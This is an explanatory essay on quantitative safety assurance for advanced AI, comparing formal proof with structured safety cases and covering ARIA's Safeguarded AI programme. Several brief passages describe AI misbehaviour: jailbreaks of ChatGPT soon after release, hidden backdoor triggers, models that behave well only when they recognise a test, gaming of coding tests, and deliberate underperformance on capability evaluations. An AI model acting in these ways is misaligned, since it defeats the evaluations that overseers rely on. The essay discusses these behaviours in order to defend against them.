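# Proof and evidence as grounds for quantitative assurance of advanced AI systems

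## What it means to put a number on an AI system's safety

Quantitative assurance of an AI system is a justified statement of how likely the system is to break a stated requirement. Engineers have long made such statements about aircraft, nuclear reactors and railway signals, where one failure can kill many people and the risk needs to be estimated before accidents happen. In the 2020s several groups of researchers proposed holding the most capable AI systems to a similar standard, but they disagree about how to get the number. Some want a mathematical proof, while others think that tests, estimates and carefully argued judgement are the best anyone will get for these systems, at least for now. The dispute is hard to follow without roughly a dozen terms, several of which are everyday words with narrower meanings here.

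### The terms

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement, together with the grounds for that confidence. A developer who feels sure without such grounds has no assurance, even if the system does meet the requirement.

A *specification* is a precise, usually mathematical, statement of what the system must or must not do. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, used air traffic control to illustrate how a wish becomes a specification. The wish is that planes never collide, but no control system can guarantee that, because collisions also depend on how alert and skilled the pilots are. Engineers can instead require the system to keep planes at least, say, two miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Rushby also warned that the specification itself may be wrong, in which case a perfectly reliable system can still be unsafe. Every number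 in this field has this limit, because it measures departures from the specification rather than harm.

A *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its outputs affect them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for AI developers to supply guarantees of this kind, explains that without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs. The air traffic system's outputs are instructions. Whether the planes then stay two miles apart depends on wind, turning circles and how fast pilots react. The world model has to describe all of these, but it can leave out anything that doesn't bear on the specification.

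A *formal proof* is a derivation written in a formal language so that a computer program can check each step. This program, called the *proof checker* or kernel, can be quite small. In this setting the theorem usually has the form "this system, in this world model, satisfies this specification". The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct (the checker, the definitions, the models, the hardware) for the proof to mean what it appears to mean.

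The *failure probability* is the chance that the system breaks its specification, and it is meaningful only with a unit, such as per hour, per mission or per use. Engineers speak of failure "per demand" for a system that stays idle until it is needed. If a chatbot fails once in a million answers and gives a hundred million answers a day, it fails about a hundred times a day.

Littlewood (2000) argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that software can be given a failure probability because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a fault will arrive. The uncertainty is about the inputs, since software does not wear out and a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody fixes the fault. Daniels and Tudor (2022) objected in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, using the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started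 on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020, so a constant chance of failure per hour describes it badly. This is a fair objection to some ways of calculating a failure probability, but a weaker objection to having one, since a person who does not know about the leap-year fault still has to decide how far to rely on the program.

A reported "failure probability" may be either a sound bound or an estimate. A *sound bound* is a figure that the true probability provably does not exceed, given the stated assumptions. An *estimate* is a best guess, which may be too high or too low. Suppose the true probability is 3 in 10,000. An estimate could be 1 in 10,000, but a sound bound could not if its assumptions hold. A sound bound could be 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 2, which would be valid but useless.

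When the grounds are of different kinds, developers set them out in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt one of the claims, pieces of evidence or steps in the argument.

### A claim and the confidence in it

A statement about an AI system's safety can involve two probabilities. One is part of the claim itself, as in "The system fails at most once in a million uses." The other is *confidence*, the degree of belief that the claim is true, as in "We are 95% sure of that." *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence to a weather forecaster's track record. If the sun appears on 19 of every 20 days for which she predicted it, the 95% describes her forecasting and is separate from what she predicts for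 tomorrow.

Take the sentence above at its word: at most one failure in a million uses, with 95% confidence. How likely is the next use to fail? It is tempting to answer "one in a million", but the remaining 5% covers the case in which the claim is false, and nothing in a false claim limits how bad the system is. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case. Write *y* for the claimed limit and *x* for the doubt. The most pessimistic belief that still fits the sentence puts all the confidence on a system that fails exactly at the limit, and all the doubt on a system that fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then

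(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.000001, this comes to 0.05000095, or about one in twenty. Almost all of that comes from the doubt, *x*. Tightening the claim to one failure in a billion would leave the answer at about one in twenty, while halving the doubt would halve it. Experts rarely hold such an extreme belief (someone who doubts "one in a million" may well think "one in a hundred thousand" instead), but the sentence alone does not rule it out.

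A single failure probability can hide the difference between doubt about a safety claim and a known failure rate. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the claim about one system is false, in which case the system might fail on every use. A second system is known to fail once in every twenty uses. Assuming the worst case for the first, both systems get a figure of about one in twenty. Over a thousand uses, the second system would fail about fifty times, while the first would almost certainly never fail if the claim is true, and at worst would fail every time if it is false. A single trial run would expose that worst case, but no amount of testing would make the second system any better, so a buyer or regulator should treat the two quite differently.

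*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses the standard terms for the two uncertainties: *aleatory* for uncertainty about what the system will do next, and *epistemic* for uncertainty about whether the assessors have judged it correctly. More evidence reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Developers can make a weaker safety claim in order to have more confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues write that a company could claim that its model poses no cyber risk, and struggle to convince anyone, or could claim that harm above a certain sum has at most a certain probability, and support that much better. British nuclear regulators faced the same choice in the early 1990s over the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000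 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the software at the weaker figure. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors had been in either number.

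### Four forms of assurance

Quantitative assurances come in roughly four forms, from the strongest wording to the weakest:

1. The system never breaks its specification, relative to a stated world model. A formal proof covers every input and every course of events that the model allows.
2. The system fails with probability at most *p*. This is a sound bound, and it too needs a proof, though the thing proved is a limit on a probability. The first form is the special case in which *p* is zero.
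3. The system probably fails with probability at most *p*. Statistical testing typically yields statements of this kind, with the confidence given alongside: Bishop and colleagues' example is a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, at 99% confidence, after 4,602 demands without a failure.
4. The system fails with probability of about *p*, as an estimate.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade ways of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10, with sound bounds and proofs at the top. They also accept a variant of the fourth form, an estimated upper bound that converges on the right value as computing time increases. Unless someone also knows how fast it converges, the estimate available when a decision is made may still be wrong by any amount.

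All three forms depend on confidence, although only the third uses the word. Even in the first two, somebody may have misdescribed the world, written the wrong specification, or trusted a faulty checker. Littlewood noted that one could in principle assign a probability to a proof's being mistaken, but that this would help less than one might hope, because a mistaken proof leaves the true failure rate completely unknown. In the formula above, setting *y* to zero for "never fails" likewise gives a worst case of *x*, the doubt about the proof and its assumptions.

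### The levels that other industries demand

The best-known targets come from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by consequence and gives each class an allowable average probability per flight hour. A "hazardous" failure, which could seriously or fatally injure a small number of people other than the crew, should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less, meaning at most about once in ten million hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would cause multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, or at most about once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, though a large fleet accumulates hours far faster than a single aircraft.

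These figures come from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authorities, preparing to certify Concorde, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore set a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA keeps these values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. It also insists that the numbers supplement engineering judgement rather than replace it, and it forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, unless that failure is so implausible that nobody expects it ever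 to happen.

Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for software, assigns no failure rate to a program, so the 10⁻⁹ does not apply to software in the way people often assume. Developers instead do what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage.

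Other industries do apply numerical bands to software. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and the automotive, railway, process and machinery industries have similar standards. According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the 2010 edition is current and a third edition is due in early 2027. The standard defines four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs, with SIL 4 for the highest risks. Each level has one numerical band for systems that act only on demand and another for systems that run continuously.

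| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are not interchangeable, because how often a system fails depends partly on how often it is used. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand fails on average once in 10,000 years if it is used once a decade, but about once every 17 minutes if it is used every second.

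Bishop and colleagues found nothing in the 2000 version of the standard about how confident an assessor must be that a system belongs in its band. The 2010 edition has an annex that ties 95% and 99% confidence to amounts of failure-free operation, but the annex is for information only. The omission matters because a small chance that a system is very bad can greatly raise its average failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three of them doubted it strongly and gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the function reached SIL 2 or better, yet the average failure probability implied by its judgements was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1.

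Each of these targets applies to one function or one type of failure. A *societal risk curve* limits the total risk by stating how often per year harm of each size may occur. A hypothetical curve might allow one accident a year that kills at least one person, one every thousand years that kills at least a hundred, and so on up to disasters that should not happen in the lifetime of a civilisation. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for advanced AI to encode such limits, ideally chosen by society through collective deliberation. Barrett and colleagues found in 2025 that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, had to decide for themselves how much rigour a given level of risk required, because no standard specified it.

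### Why a large neural network is harder to assure than ordinary code

Programmers write ordinary code line by line, and development assurance depends on a reviewer being able to check which requirement each line serves. A neural network computes its outputs from a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusted until the outputs looked right on examples. Engineers wrote the training program, but nobody wrote the rules that the trained network follows, so there is no design document to compare those rules with.

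The inputs are also open-ended. For simple aircraft systems, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing, which means trying everything the system can do, but a chatbot accepts any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and there is no obvious way to identify the ones that matter. The mix of inputs also shifts after release, sometimes because of the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, in which case a safety record from before that change would no longer apply.

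The safety requirement can also be hard to specify. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept these problems but reply that the difficulty varies a great deal with the task, and that it can shrink when one specifies the whole system rather than its parts. For example, one can state mathematically that a car must not hit anyone, even though nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

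## The case for formal proof

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most sweeping case for proof. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people should run powerful AI only if it carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets requirements people have set. It calls proof the only path to controlling *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A year later, both men joined Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in making a broader and more cautious case. This larger group considers proof the best of several kinds of guarantee, and its firm claim is that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in the most dangerous systems.

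### Every input, including the ones an attacker would pick

A very small program can show what proof adds to testing. Computers usually store a whole number in 64 bits, which allows 2⁶⁴ different values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An absolute-value function takes one such number and returns it without any minus sign, so 5 and −5 both give 5. The specification is that the result is never negative. The obvious code returns −*x* if *x* is negative and *x* otherwise.

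A billion tests on different inputs would cover about 5 in 10¹¹ of the possibilities. At a billion tests per second, covering all of them would take about 585 years. The code has a fault that a billion random tests would have only about one chance in 18 billion of finding. The 64-bit numbers run from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. Negating it should give 2⁶³, which is one too large to store. On most computers the result wraps around to −2⁶³, so the function returns a negative number.

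Anyone who tries to prove the specification runs into the fault straight away, because the proof needs −*x* to fit into 64 bits. One repair is to add a rule that returns the largest number, 2⁶³ − 1, when *x* is −2⁶³. The proof for the repaired function has three cases:

1. If *x* = −2⁶³, the function returns 2⁶³ − 1, which is positive.
2. If *x* lies between −2⁶³ + 1 and −1, then −*x* lies between 1 and 2⁶³ − 1. All of those numbers fit into 64 bits, so the computer works out −*x* exactly, and the result is positive.
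3. If *x* is 0 or more, the function returns *x* itself, which is not negative.

Every 64-bit number falls under one of these cases, so the result is never negative. A proof for 128-bit numbers would not need to be any longer, but testing every number would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times as long.

The example somewhat overstates the advantage of proof, since an experienced tester would have tried the lowest number on purpose. In a large program, though, nobody knows all the unusual cases to test. With random inputs, the original two-rule code fails about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ uses, which is rarer than any regulator requires, but an attacker who chooses the inputs can make it fail at will. The proof of the repaired code rules out any input that would cause this failure.

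Both papers rely heavily on this point because they expect people and other AI systems to attack advanced AI deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers can always turn out to be less skilled than later attackers. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model and use cryptography to make it practically impossible to find without knowing what it is. A capable system might also recognise tests from features that only test inputs have, and behave well only during those tests. A proof that covers all inputs includes those that contain a hidden trigger and those that were never tested.

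### Hard to find, easy to check

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Finding a proof means searching among these candidates, while checking one only requires going through a single string step by step. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python code and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Finding a proof has usually taken far more work. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), puts the effort of verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, at about 27 person-years.

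This imbalance lets an untrusted AI do the hard work of finding a proof, because the checker rejects a false proof whatever the AI's motives. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. The checker is also useful in training. An AI that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to pass those particular tests without solving the problem. David Dalrymple, interviewed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), said that this is much harder when the AI has to prove its code correct for all cases.

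Tegmark and Omohundro also had a reason for expecting the search to get faster. Suppose that finding a proof of length 2*n* takes 2²ⁿ attempts. If someone can supply a statement that the proof reaches halfway, each half can be found separately, which takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ attempts. With *n* = 50, that cuts the work from about 10³⁰ attempts to about 2 × 10¹⁵. Finding a good halfway statement is hard too, but programmers already build large programs from small parts and usually have some informal reason for believing that each part works. AI could start from those reasons. Their expectation that AI would soon make proving things about programs much faster has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

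The check covers only the theorem as written. A function that returns 7 for every input satisfies the specification "never negative", and an AI that could write its own specification might choose one equally weak. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People would write the specifications, and AI would help them notice omissions. Checkers can also have bugs, and Ammann's letter lists them among the programs that most need verifying.

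As a further precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training the proving AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. Such a system would know little about people and have no way to act on the world. Developers have mostly taken a different approach. Ammann describes a team that used a general-purpose model, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite a widely used compression library and prove that decompressing a file always restores the original. When the prover is a general-purpose model, safety depends on the checker and on how tightly the developer confines the model.

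The same imbalance appears in *certificates*, mathematical objects whose existence implies that a system has some property. For example, engineers can show that a controller will always bring a power grid back to a steady state by finding a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is steady, much as a ball loses height until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. This quantity is called a Lyapunov function, and it spares them from following every possible course of events, which would be infeasible. Ammann, in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026), points out that training a neural network can produce a Lyapunov function where nobody could write one by hand, and that checking it is far easier than finding it.

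### What counts as guaranteed safe

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced from a world model, a specification, and a *verifier*, the method that establishes how well the system meets the specification in that world model. They say the specification should encode the risks that society has decided to accept. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability, or some comparable assurance. The world model must cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and where it simplifies, it should if possible err on the side of caution.

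The formal version of the definition has four parts, written ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩:

- π is the AI system's *policy*. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
- *m* is the world model. Given the state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It can return several because modellers often have no good grounds for picking one.
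- ψ is the specification, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model.
- *V* is the verifier. It computes or estimates that number, and it may return a range.

The system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies within a permitted set. Suppose ψ is the probability of a collision and anything up to one in a million is acceptable. If the verifier returns "between 0 and one in ten million", the system qualifies. If it returns "between 0 and one in a thousand", the system doesn't qualify, even though its true collision probability may be acceptable. The developer then needs a safer system or a more precise analysis.

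The definition doesn't restrict how developers build the AI, which can remain a black box. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates programs from the older language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model describes which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. Verification applies to the translated program, so nobody has to understand the language model that wrote it.

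Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of such networks look too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning, and developers would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, either by having AI write it or through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what computations a trained network performs. They expect little or no loss of performance, because they think networks owe their advantage to how they learn rather than how they run. That is a large assumption, and Dalrymple and colleagues treat the approach as one option among several. They note that good behaviour can be much more complicated than the world it takes place in. For example, a program that plays chess well is more complicated than the rules of chess.

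### Assumptions that others can inspect

Anyone who states a theorem about a system has to write down its assumptions. The proof about absolute values depends on how 64-bit arithmetic works. If its author had instead assumed whole numbers of unlimited size, the faulty two-rule code would have passed, with a valid proof that did not apply to any real computer. But a critic could have found the mistaken assumption in the theorem. A record of successful tests also depends on an assumption, that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, but testers can easily leave it unstated.

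Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is their answer to people who doubt that anyone could model the world accurately enough. They compare this with industries in which developers must list the assumptions behind their risk figures, so that a regulator or the public can reject those assumptions. Rival companies or states could also check the same proof without trusting each other. Dalrymple and colleagues credit this sort of low-trust verification with helping several nuclear treaties succeed.

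Writing an assumption down does not make it true, and a list of thousands may be too long for anyone to check, even if it is open to inspection. Ammann expects careful auditing of specifications and assumptions to become the main human task, because these will make up most of the trusted base as AI takes over the search for proofs.

### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked as intended.

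| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random content |
| 4 | Searches automatically for failures, using only the system's responses |
| 5 | Searches automatically, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
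| 7 | Does the same, but tries the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much it has covered so far |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the failure probability, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Levels 1 to 3 are ordinary testing. A standard set of tests lets outsiders compare one system with another, and random templates reach situations that a fixed list would miss. At levels 4 and 5, a tool feeds the system an input and uses the response to choose a next input that is more likely to cause a failure, a technique called *fuzzing*. On the absolute-value function, a level 5 tool could track which rule the code follows for each input, try numbers at the edges and quite possibly hit −2⁶³. If it found no failure, however, nobody could say how much assurance that gave.

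Levels 6 and 7 add the assurance that the search would eventually cover everything. At a billion tests per second, this would take 585 years for the absolute-value function, and for a chatbot it would take too long to be useful. Level 8 is the first at which a tester can stop after a finite time and state how much the search may have missed. Dalrymple and colleagues also set their threshold for strong guarantees at this level, although their definition admits estimates that merely converge.

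A level 8 verifier reports how much of the input space it has left uncovered, but that amount may be large. After a billion tests, such a verifier for the absolute-value function would correctly report that it had covered about 5 in 10¹¹ of the inputs, which is too few to be reassuring. Even a tiny uncovered remainder is reassuring only if inputs arrive more or less at random, because an attacker will search the remainder. Where attacks are the main worry, the argument for proof supports level 9 specifically, with a bound that holds whatever inputs the attacker chooses.

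Level 10 adds human understanding. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient when the guarantee is a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checker. They recommend that developers work on all levels at once rather than wait for the top level, using easier tests now and replacing them with proofs where those become feasible.

### Whether anything less will do

Tegmark and Omohundro support their "only path" claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because real computers have a finite number of states, they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AGI may find that way.

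For a finite system the inference is sound, since one could in principle prove a true safety property by listing all the states and checking each one. But such a proof can be impossibly long, because even a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible memory states. A system might be safe and yet have no proof short enough for anyone to write, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having the proof, but they reply that people would then be relying on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a better argument than the one from Gödel. It gives people a strong reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that they can get one.

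Both papers also argue that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, with evidence good enough to justify high confidence, rather than others having to show that the systems are dangerous. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally strict safety certification. Dalrymple and colleagues think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as dangerous if they fail, and conclude that those systems should meet standards at least as strict.

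Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal with drug regulation. Drug companies pay for large clinical trials because they cannot sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A similar rule for AI would make developers pay for safety research. Enforcement would be automatic, because makers of powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only code with a proof of compliance. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan would fail at every stage.

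These comparisons make a good case for putting the burden on developers, but a weaker one for proof. Clinical trials yield statistical evidence, and aviation authorities generally accept software because it was developed through a disciplined process, without a formal proof of the code. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the figure below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without a machine-checked proof for each bridge. The case for proof in AI therefore has to rest on what is different about AI, above all that it faces attackers and that its situation keeps changing. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a safety case to use experiments, theory or both.

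Thorough testing is also expensive, and developers presumably have to repeat it for each new system, which tempts them to test less thoroughly. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that once good specifications and verification methods exist, checking the next system will cost much less. The saving depends on how well a specification written for one system fits the next.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

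The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to a programme that David Dalrymple designed based on these ideas. According to Ammann, the original plan of early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that verifies the AI's outputs before letting them through. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

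The programme had three strands. The first was to build tools, including languages for writing world models and specifications and a platform for checking proofs. The second was to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that a gatekeeper would need. The third was to try the result on practical problems, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications among the intended uses. ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory behind the tools, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine teams would work on applications.

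In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, shortly before applications for the £18 million were due to close. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He no longer thought a dedicated team was worth the money, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. The £18 million went to the tools instead. Dalrymple also widened their purpose from control systems for physical equipment to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

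Early in 2026 ARIA also changed the applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. The original plan had relied on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA now writes on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that goes through it, so it does little good if anyone can run an equally capable model without one. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as programme director by May 2026, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She wanted the programme to focus on making society harder to attack.

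These changes partly reverse the roles of AI and proof. In 2024 the main idea was to use proofs to make AI safe to deploy. By 2026 the programme was mostly using AI to find proofs about other software, so that attackers with AI would have fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. Verified control systems that contain neural networks remain a longer-term aim. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, and it had not yet tried a gatekeeper at scale. The change therefore does not refute the original argument, but it leaves the most ambitious part of the idea largely untested.

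In May 2026 ARIA invited proposals for the cybersecurity work, with about £20 million available. Ammann's letter explains that a proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once, whereas finding and patching bugs one at a time helps attackers about as much as defenders, who also need time to install each patch. Teams work in eight-week sprints. At the end of each sprint, an independent *red team* plays the attacker and tries to break what they have built. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite target was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

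By the start of December 2026, ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. A rolling call for more proposals offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per building team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

Results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the theory projects had closed by September 2026. One of the application teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA had not yet reported results from the eight cybersecurity projects, which will be the programme's first substantial test of whether AI can produce proofs for software that people rely on. Ammann lists as an open question how much AI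 can help if future models are less reliable or less well aligned than today's.

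## The case for structured argument from evidence

A theorem about an AI system takes the system's specification and world model as given. Someone still has to judge whether they are right, and no further theorem can settle that without assumptions of its own. For requirements as hard to specify as "never give harmful advice", developers have no theorem at all. Some safety engineers and AI researchers therefore hold that decisions about advanced AI must rest on a safety case, which combines evidence with a written argument for why that evidence is good enough. The evidence can include a proof, alongside test results and expert judgement.

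*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of structured argument from evidence to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out a stricter version in *Assurance 2.0*, partly because they had seen existing safety cases struggle with systems that rely on machine learning. They treat the argument as an approximation to a proof, written in ordinary language. Each step should follow as strictly as in a proof, but the premises are only "reasonable or plausible", so the conclusion is too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched what a case for a current model might look like, without claiming that the sketch would be sufficient.

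### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has the shape of a tree, with a claim at the top, such as "this test process is sound". An argument step connects this claim to subclaims: the method for telling right results from wrong ones is sound, the testers followed a sound procedure, and the software they tested is the software customers will get. Each subclaim rests either on further subclaims or directly on evidence.

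If anything else could spoil the tests, all three subclaims might be true and the top claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add a *side claim* that these are the only threats to a sound test process, and require evidence for it. This makes the step deductive, meaning that the top claim must be true if everything below it is. Many existing safety cases use steps in which the subclaims only make the top claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such steps in an early draft of a safety case, but they suggest filling each gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", so that nobody forgets it.

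Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim, as when testers used last year's version of the system. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they make the search for defeaters a required part of the work. One method is to have a separate team write a *countercase*, an argument that the top claim is false, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. The safety case is finished when its writers have dealt with every doubt they found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Other doubts will remain, but the writers must have identified and deliberately accepted them.

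### A worked case: the novice attacker

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for this argument. The following case is a simplified version with invented numbers.

The developer first makes the claim precise. "Novice" becomes a person without technical training, "materially help" becomes raising that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the attack becomes finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer uses *proxy tasks*, exercises that should predict performance in the real attack. Security trainers already use suitable exercises, capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string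 of characters.

Say there are 40 tasks on finding flaws and 40 on exploiting them. With only a search engine, novices solve about 4 in each set and apprentices about 16. The developer sets a limit of 12 in either set. Novices using the model solve 7 and 5, and a program that runs the model automatically, without a person, solves 9 and 6. The case then has four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Response |
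|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone who cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the attack | Experts compare the tasks with the steps of known attacks | The developer may have picked tasks its model does badly | An outside body picks the tasks |
| 2. Anyone who scores below 12 is below apprentice level | Apprentices average 16 | Separate scores may hide what the model can do when both skills combine | Add tasks that need both skills |
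| 3. With the model's help, scores stay below 12 | The highest score is 9 | Volunteers may try less hard than criminals | Pay volunteers for each task they solve |
| 4. The testers got the best out of the model | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they tried, with an independent review | Attackers may find better methods later | Keep the limit well under 16 and retest when new methods appear |

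If all four subclaims are true, the top claim follows, because the model's best performance is below the limit, the limit is below apprentice level, and the tasks stand in for the attack. Without the fourth subclaim, the low scores might reflect a lack of effort by the testers. Goemans and colleagues add that a model might also underperform on purpose, and they suggest training the model on worked solutions to bring out any hidden ability.

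The case can also fail after release. If somebody publishes a better program for running the model that raises the model's score to 14, the third subclaim is false and the developer can no longer make the top claim, even though the model hasn't changed.

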